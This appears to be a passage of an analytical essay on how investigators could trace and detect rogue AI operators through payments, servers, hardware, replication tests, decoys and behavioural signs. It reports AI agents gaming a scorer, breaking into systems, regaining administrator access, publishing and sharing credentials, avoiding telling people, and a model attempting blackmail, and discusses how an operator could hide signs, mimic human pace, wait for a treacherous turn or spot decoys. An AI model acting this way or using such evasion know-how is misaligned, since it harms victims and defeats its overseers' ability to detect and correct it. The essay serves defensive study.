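There is little evidence that agents can manage people over a longer period. Rogue AI Agent Tracker's *Week ending May 15* (2026) describes a trial at Andon Cafe in which agents coordinated human labour through ordinary business channels. A language model wrote that post, so it is a weak source. The café's staff were also willing, so the trial is a poor guide to how people would react to a hostile operator.

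When an AI hires someone, that person can become suspicious and call the police, a source of warning that is lost when the AI plans internally. The marketplace also has the job description, the messages, the worker's identity and the payment record. But the worker may know only an email address and where to leave a parcel. Lawful AI agents may hire people too, so analysts would need to look at what the job was and what else the same customer paid for.

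### Payments

An AI can't open a bank account in its own name. It has to use its principal's money, a victim's card, an invented identity or a cryptocurrency wallet, which needs no name. Banks and card companies record who paid whom, when and how much. Many cryptocurrencies record transactions on a public ledger, so anyone can follow money from one wallet address to the next. To learn who owns a wallet, investigators usually need the records of an exchange that turned the cryptocurrency into ordinary money.

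Payments by software are becoming more common. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* classified more than 1,000 finance tools for agents by how much they let an agent do. From December 2024 to July 2025, a growing share of new tools let agents carry out trades and transfers instead of only reading and analysing data. AISI relied on publishers' descriptions and didn't check whether the tools worked as described. Still, a payment made by an agent is unlikely to be much of a warning sign in itself, though the source of the money may connect accounts that otherwise look separate.

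In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to train their own models on Claude's answers. The accounts made more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, or about 670 each, which would not stand out in a single account. AI News' *Anthropic Claude faces industrial scale AI model distillation* reports that, in one campaign, the accounts shared payment methods and sent synchronised traffic, and metadata led Anthropic to specific researchers. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Firms Hit Claude with Distillation Attacks, Anthropic Warns* adds that Anthropic compared internet addresses and looked for signs of shared infrastructure.

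Anthropic made the attribution itself, and it competes with the companies it accused. If the attribution is right, a provider used shared objects to link accounts that were meant to look unrelated. But people ran these campaigns, so the links could lead to named individuals.

### Machines, hardware and deliveries

An AI operator can often get hosting without paying for it. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that in one AISI run, an agent on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol solved four CAPTCHAs and opened accounts with six providers of domain names and internet connections. To link the accounts, investigators would need a detail common to all six, such as an email address or the machine they pointed to.

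The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on OpenAI's machines and kept stolen data in somebody else's storage account. OpenAI also found that they had broken into an application run by a customer of the cloud firm Modal and used it as a base. Modal's bills would have led investigators to that customer. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, which Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark covers in his newsletter, describes an agent that copies itself from one machine to the next by breaking in, so it has no central server for defenders to shut down. Such an agent would leave no rental records of its own, and investigators would have to rely on evidence from the victims' machines.

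If an operator buys hardware, the seller has an invoice, a delivery address and usually serial numbers. Each serial number belongs to one item, so it can link a server seized by police to the customer who ordered it. Second-hand sales can break this link.

Someone has to receive a delivery, connect a server or walk into a building. Clark notes that an independent AI with physical goals would need to control robots or get people to work for it. If a person does the work, investigators can use the usual methods on that person's phone, movements and contacts. Two orders delivered to the same private flat are strongly linked, but a shared parcel depot is not a strong link because it serves thousands of customers.

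### Two accounts, one card and one server

Suppose investigators know that account A, at a model provider, belongs to an AI operator that broke into a hospital. Account B, at a freelance marketplace, has hired someone to collect a parcel. The accounts have different names and have never exchanged a message, but they used the same payment card and logged in from the same rented server.

Accounts A and B have no direct tie in the graph, but three two-step paths connect them, one through the card, one through the server and one through a popular email service that both use. An analyst who only counted steps would treat all three alike.

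Weighing each path by how many unrelated accounts share its middle object works better. Suppose the marketplace has a million accounts, one of which belongs to A's operator, and the operator would use the same object for both accounts half the time. The odds that B is the operator's account start at about 1 to a million. The table applies the entity-resolution method to each object separately.

| Object that A and B share | Unrelated accounts that share it, per million | Likelihood ratio | Odds that B is the operator's account |
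|---|---|---|---|
| Popular email service | 500,000 | 1 | 1 to 1,000,000 |
| Address of a popular proxy service | 2,000 | 250 | 1 to 4,000 |
| Rented server | 5 | 100,000 | 1 to 10 |
| Payment card | 1 | 500,000 | 1 to 2 |

The email service provides no evidence, because half of all innocent accounts use it too. Linking every pair of its users on the marketplace would also add about 125 billion ties to the graph, whereas linking five accounts on one server adds ten. Analysts can leave such services out before they search for paths and lose almost no evidence.

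The card and the server together would raise the odds to 50,000 to 1 if they were independent, but they may not be, since criminals could sell stolen cards and server access as a package. If one in ten unrelated users of the card also used the server, the server's likelihood ratio would be only 5, and the combined odds would be 2.5 to 1. Investigators should therefore find out who rented the server, and how they paid, before counting the server as independent evidence.

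The model provider and the marketplace each see only one account, so neither could draw this graph alone. The card company sees both payments. Investigators who start from A's card could ask the card company for the card's other payments, without asking the marketplace to search all its customers. The card can connect the accounts even if it was stolen.

A private object also loses its value as evidence of a link if it becomes public. In another AISI run, according to The Hacker News, a Mythos 5 agent deliberately published an access token for its GitHub account. Agents in three other runs, including one running on GPT-5.6 Sol, found and used the token, and the first agent left them written rules for sharing the account. Once the token was public, an analyst would have needed those rules to show that the agents were cooperating.

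### How much can an AI obtain by itself?

To support itself, an AI would have to complete many of these exchanges without a principal. AISI's trends report includes tests of the steps an AI would need to copy itself across the internet, such as buying computing power from a cloud firm and passing a financial service's identity checks. On 11 of the 20 tests, the best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time. By summer 2025, two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. They were better at getting money and computing power than at copying themselves onto a machine and keeping access to it.

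The tasks were simplified, and AISI thought the models of the time were unlikely to succeed in real conditions. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reports that AISI had no evidence of models trying to copy themselves spontaneously. Models have improved a lot since, so the 60% is probably too low for late 2026.

The tests divide replication into four stages: obtaining the model's weights, obtaining computers, copying the model onto them and keeping access to them. If an AI had an independent 60% chance of succeeding at each stage, it would complete all four in 13% of attempts (0.6⁴) and fail nearly seven times on average before its first success. Some failures would leave a declined payment, a rejected identity document or an abandoned account. Hosting firms already see many such traces from ordinary fraudsters, so the traces would be useful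 mainly if the same document or card appeared at several firms.

The models' strength at the early stages is a problem for anyone relying on identity checks. If an AI can pass a check with an invented identity, the check won't keep it out or give investigators a true name. The check may still give them a document or photograph that they can match with another application.

### The argument over rogue replication

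METR published *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* in 2024, and researchers and commentators have continued to argue over whether AI systems could spread and support themselves outside human control. One scenario, *AI 2027 - Rogue Replication Timeline*, described about 100,000 rogue instances by November 2026, with 70% of them seeking income. By contrast, in both of the incidents that AISI and OpenAI disclosed in summer 2026, the models ran on computing provided by the organisations testing them, and they were trying to pass tests, not to make money.

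Sceptics argue that a rogue AI would become easier to notice as it grew. Even if the authorities couldn't stop it from earning money through crime, they might stop it from spending the money on computing power. Large models are also expensive to run, and a rogue AI would have to compete with everyone else for chips. Others reply that customers routinely rent machines with eight GPUs, so a rule strict enough to block a rogue AI would also obstruct many lawful customers. A rogue AI might also steal computing power.

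Each side seems right at a different scale. By the earlier estimate, 1,000 agents need about 50 GPUs, or seven such machines, to write their output. The 100,000 instances in the scenario would need about 5,000 GPUs, or 55,000 if they read ten times as much as they wrote. A small group could be one customer among thousands, but a group that large would have to rent from many firms or be a conspicuous customer of a few.

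### With a principal, inside a company and alone

When an AI works for a person, most of the old methods still apply. Someone has to pay for the operation or receive the proceeds, and that person has a bank account, a phone and contacts. Stolen cards and access keys may hide who paid for the computing, but money from extortion still has to reach somebody who can spend it. Investigators who identify that somebody can treat the AI as one of the person's tools.

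An AI inside a large company may not need to buy anything. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) defines a "rogue deployment" as a set of agents that runs autonomously without human knowledge or permission. METR studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to its *Progress Report* (2026), the agents could plausibly have started a minimal rogue deployment, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept it running against a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected sturdier deployments to become much more plausible within months.

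A company needs a reason to start such an investigation, and it might find one in its own records. It can link each running job to the credentials it uses, the chips it occupies, the budget that pays for it and the employee who launched it. A 50-GPU job that nobody recognises would deserve attention. An outside service can't make these links, because it would see only a large AI company using a lot of computing.

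An independent AI lies between these cases. It has no salary, family or employer to investigate, but everything it rents or buys involves another party. If it steals what it needs, its victims' records may still have a wallet, server or key in common. The trail won't end at a principal, so investigators would use it mainly to cut off supplies. They could ask an exchange to freeze the money and hosting firms to close the servers, ideally on the same day, because the AI could use any remaining money to rent new servers or any remaining servers to earn more money.

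## Which signs survive if the AI knows what analysts look for?

When investigators freeze an AI operator's money or close its servers, they give it a clue about which records led them there. The operator may then change whatever gave it away, as a smuggler changes phones after losing a courier to a phone tap. A likelihood ratio measured on operators who weren't trying to hide a sign may therefore not hold once analysts start acting on that sign.

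### Regularities that dissolve under pressure

Economists faced this problem in the 1970s. The original version of economist Charles Goodhart's law, quoted in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018), holds that a pattern in past data is likely to break down when someone starts using it to control what people do. *What is Goodhart's Law?* (Steele, 1999) explains that the pattern may be real but depend on the institutions in force when the data were collected.

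Lucas's *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976) makes a similar criticism of the models that governments used to compare economic policies. One of its examples is household spending. Suppose people spend 90% of any income they expect to last and save windfalls. If 80% of the variation in income is lasting, a statistician will find that an extra dollar of income goes with 72 cents of extra spending (0.9 × 0.8). If the government then starts making one-off payments, so that only 20% of the variation is lasting, the figure drops to 18 cents. The statistician's rule no longer works, even though people still decide how much to spend in the same way.

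Lucas concluded that a model's success at short-term forecasting is no evidence that it can predict the effects of a new policy. Analysts adopt a new policy, in this sense, when they start acting on a sign. A detector that caught 90% of last year's intruders may catch far fewer after its makers publish how it works.

AI operators may adapt faster than people do, because they can read published research on detection and a single software update can change thousands of copies. The agents in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face read the paper that described their hacking test. According to Dwarkesh Podcast's *Ajeya Cotra*, an interview with one of the outside investigators, they seem to have taken the ideas for all their cheating projects from it. The paper also led them to believe, mistakenly, that a scorer would check how they got their answers. It described such a check, but OpenAI's version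 of the test left it out.

A sign can also disappear even if no AI knows that analysts look for it. If a developer penalises a model whenever a monitor raises an alarm, training may favour behaviour the monitor misses. Cotra points out that the same effect can happen more slowly when a company catches a model misbehaving, retires it and tries a slightly different training method. The problem may just not show in the next model.

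### What a sign costs to hide

A sign is more likely to last if hiding it is expensive. Suppose that suppressing a sign would cost an operator a share *s* of what the operation is worth, and that showing it would lead someone to stop the operation with probability *d*. If suppression always works and a stopped operation is worth nothing, the operator gains by hiding the sign whenever:

**s < d**

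An operator should change its writing style if doing so reduces the operation's value by 1%, even if its usual style carries only a 2% risk. This also explains why regularities disappear when analysts act on them. While analysts ignore a sign, *d* is close to zero and operators have no reason to hide it. The more often analysts act on it, the more of the operation's value an operator will give up to remove it.

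The operation must also still be able to succeed after the AI slows it down or shrinks it to hide a sign. Some operations fail below a certain speed or size, for instance because the target will change its passwords next week. The table gives rough judgements for seven kinds of sign. Imitation means looking like a person or a lawful agent, not just leaving fewer traces.

| Sign | Cost of suppressing or imitating it | Can the operation succeed at that price? |
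|---|---|---|
| Clock times | Low for choosing different hours, high for also working no faster than a person | Yes, if it needs few actions or has plenty of time |
| Wording | Very low | Almost always |
| Action habits | Some speed and reliability, because the agent gives up methods that work well for it | Usually, with more failed attempts |
| Contact patterns | Low for copies with separate jobs, high for copies that need each other's discoveries | Yes for simple repeated attacks, less often for a long intrusion into one network |
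| Compute use | Low for passing as an ordinary customer, but no operator can do without computing | Yes for a small group, with more difficulty for a large one |
| Payments | The price of a false or stolen identity, and the risk that a victim complains | Often, unless somebody has to collect money at the end |
| Contact with the target | Lost time and opportunities from making fewer attempts, but some contact is unavoidable | Only if a few attempts are enough |

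An AI's wording and action habits are the signs least likely to survive. In the experiments on recognising models, classifiers largely recovered after agents changed their behaviour, but only because researchers had labelled examples of the new behaviour.

A sign can be hard for an AI to avoid and still be uninformative. Lawful customers also have to use computing, for example, so its likelihood ratio is close to 1 whether or not anyone tries to hide. Knowing how hard a sign is to avoid helps analysts judge how long its likelihood ratio will hold, but they still need to find out how large that ratio is. Contact with the target is the best sign by both measures, provided that few outsiders have reason to make that kind of contact.

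### Working at a person's pace

Suppose an agent takes one action every 30 seconds, day and night, and an investigator is looking for intruders who work faster or longer than a person could. To avoid attention, the agent imitates someone who works 40 hours a week and takes one action every two minutes.

| How the agent works | Actions a week | Throughput given up |
|---|---|---|
| Day and night, at its own pace | 20,160 | None |
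| 40 hours a week, at its own pace | 4,800 | 76% |
| 40 hours a week, at a person's pace | 1,200 | 94% |

The two speeds are invented, but the 76% depends only on how many of the week's 168 hours the agent works. If the operation's value is proportional to the number of actions, the agent should accept the 94% loss only if the chance that someone stops it would otherwise exceed 94%.

Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 actions from the July attack, which took days. At 1,200 a week, they would have taken nearly 15 weeks. That would give a company time to replace credentials and fix flaws, so watching for inhuman speed may be worthwhile even if it never catches anyone. But many of those actions were probably wasted, because hundreds of agents were exploring at once. A spy who wants one document might need only a few hundred actions, which would take less than a week even at the slower pace.

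An operator could recover its speed by running 17 such agents, each passing for a different person. It would then need 17 credible identities, and any card or server they shared could connect them. Seventeen strangers taking an interest in the same company within a week may also attract attention. Hiding one sign often creates others when the underlying need stays the same, and here the operator still needs to take a large number of actions.

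### An AI that waits

An AI could avoid nearly all these drawbacks by doing nothing wrong until nobody can stop it. In *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher imagines a period in which smarter systems cause fewer accidents, so people conclude that smarter AI is safer. Researchers then test a much more capable system in a closed environment, see only good behaviour, and release it. Once it is strong enough, it turns on them without warning, which Bostrom calls the treacherous turn.

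*Treacherous Turn*, a short article on the forum LessWrong, explains why an AI with its own goals might behave this way. While the AI is weak, it gains more from cooperating than from fighting, and its operators could shut it down or change its goals if it seemed hostile. Once it can resist them and take what it wants by force, it no longer has a reason to cooperate.

If the argument is right, a waiting AI behaves exactly like a well-meaning one until it stops waiting. Until then, every observation has a likelihood ratio of 1, so even ten years of good conduct would not change the odds that the AI is well-meaning. Bostrom adds that even a malfunction might mislead, because an AI that expected its successor to share its goals could fail in a way that persuaded engineers to trust that successor.

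The agents of July 2026 were much less patient than this. Redwood Research's summary of the investigation reports that they "only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans". The agents that regained administrator access at OpenAI on 19 July were so conspicuous that security staff soon shut them down, whereas Bostrom's AI avoids revealing itself while people can still stop it.

Cotra finds this only mildly comforting. In an interview after her August 2026 post about the attack, she argued that the agents' carelessness about being noticed by people probably came from their situation. They went to great lengths to fool an automated scorer because they had read about one. She thinks that if they had read that people would check their work, they would probably have tried as hard to deceive people. This seems plausible. It would mean the agents were easy to see because they hadn't thought of hiding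 from people, not because hiding was hard, so the same signs could be missing in the next model.

Some critics of such warnings replied that the agents had only done what anyone should expect of models trained for high scores. That may be true, but it doesn't reassure an analyst, because the same training would reward caution if caution raised scores.

A better reply is that many copies would all have to stay disciplined. If each of 1,000 copies had a one in 1,000 chance of giving itself away in a given month, the chance that none of them did would be 37% over one month and about 1 in 160,000 over a year. The July agents differed in their willingness to take risks for the group. One proposed a series of experiments that could ruin the result of any agent that ran them. Others ran them, but the agent that proposed them backed out when its turn came to run a riskier version.

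This calculation assumes that the copies slip independently, which is doubtful. Cotra reports that the agents barely thought about notifying people, and that those that did all decided against it. If each of the 1,200 agents on the message board had independently had a 1% chance of telling someone, the chance of none doing so would be about 1 in 170,000. Either the true chance was much lower or the agents' decisions were strongly correlated. Copies that think alike may well all keep quiet, though they may also all make the same mistake.

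Waiting is also risky for the AI. An agent's run ends when its budget runs out, and developers may retrain or replace its model within months. To continue a plan beyond that, the agent has to leave notes or recruit successors, and people may find the notes. If a hidden group had a 5% chance of being discovered each month, it would have a 54% chance of staying hidden for one year and a 29% chance of staying hidden for two.

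Cotra agrees that more time gives people more chances to notice, but doubts that a group that had to wait twice as long would necessarily be caught. The group could use each new model to hide better. If the monthly risk halved in the second year, its chance of lasting two years would rise to 40%. She also thinks agents may already be able to set up a lasting covert group inside an AI company, or will probably be able to within six months unless security improves greatly.

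Sceptics answer that computing is scarce and expensive, so somebody would notice if an AI took any. Cotra envisages 100 to 10,000 agents, and by the earlier estimate even 10,000 would need only about 500 GPUs to write their output. A small firm would notice that much missing, but a company with huge data centres might not. The sceptics' point still helps distinguish an AI that only waits from one that prepares. Bostrom seems right that observation can't expose an AI that does nothing but behave well. But an AI that builds up strength needs computing, access and ways to reach its successors, and those may leave records.

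### Decoys

Analysts can also plant decoys to expose a hostile agent. A decoy is a file, account or credential that has no real use and alerts its owner when someone opens or uses it. The owner doesn't need to know how employees or agents normally behave, because none of them has a legitimate reason to open or use the decoy.

The July agents used the same principle against the scorer. They rigged their answer files so that reading one sent a message to the board. The earliest messages showed only that something had read the file, but later ones included part of the command that had read it.

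Suppose the odds that an agent on a company's network is hostile are 1 to 10,000. If 30% of hostile agents would use a decoy credential and only one lawful agent in 100,000 would, an alarm has a likelihood ratio of 30,000 and raises the odds to 3 to 1. But a lawful agent may try any password it finds when its own doesn't work. If one in 1,000 used the decoy, the ratio would drop to 300 and the odds after an alarm would be only about 1 to 33. The owner therefore has to check how often innocent users set off the decoy. A login with a decoy credential is also better evidence than an opened file, because backup programs and security scanners open files all the time.

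Decoys hold up well against an operator that knows about them, because it still has to decide what to touch. If 10 of the 100 credentials on a network are decoys and the operator can't tell which, it has a 42% chance of hitting at least one when it tries five and a 90% chance when it tries 20. It can lower the risk only by also leaving real credentials unused. This protection disappears if the operator can recognise the decoys, as agents in one experiment recognised a published trap. If agents share a message board, a single agent that recognises a decoy could warn the rest.

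Decoys also work only where someone has placed them. A company can plant them on its own network, but an outside intelligence service usually needs the company's help. An alarm shows that something touched a decoy, but not who sent it or why. An operator that already has the access it needs may never come across a decoy.

Decoys are weakest against an AI that is waiting to act. An AI that ignores a tempting credential may be well behaved, or it may suspect a test. Claude Sonnet 4.5 attempted blackmail more often when researchers suppressed its recognition that a scenario was fictional, so good behaviour in an obvious test is poor evidence about behaviour elsewhere. Developers could make the problem worse by training a model to leave decoys alone, because they would then see fewer alarms whether the model had become safer or only better at spotting decoys.
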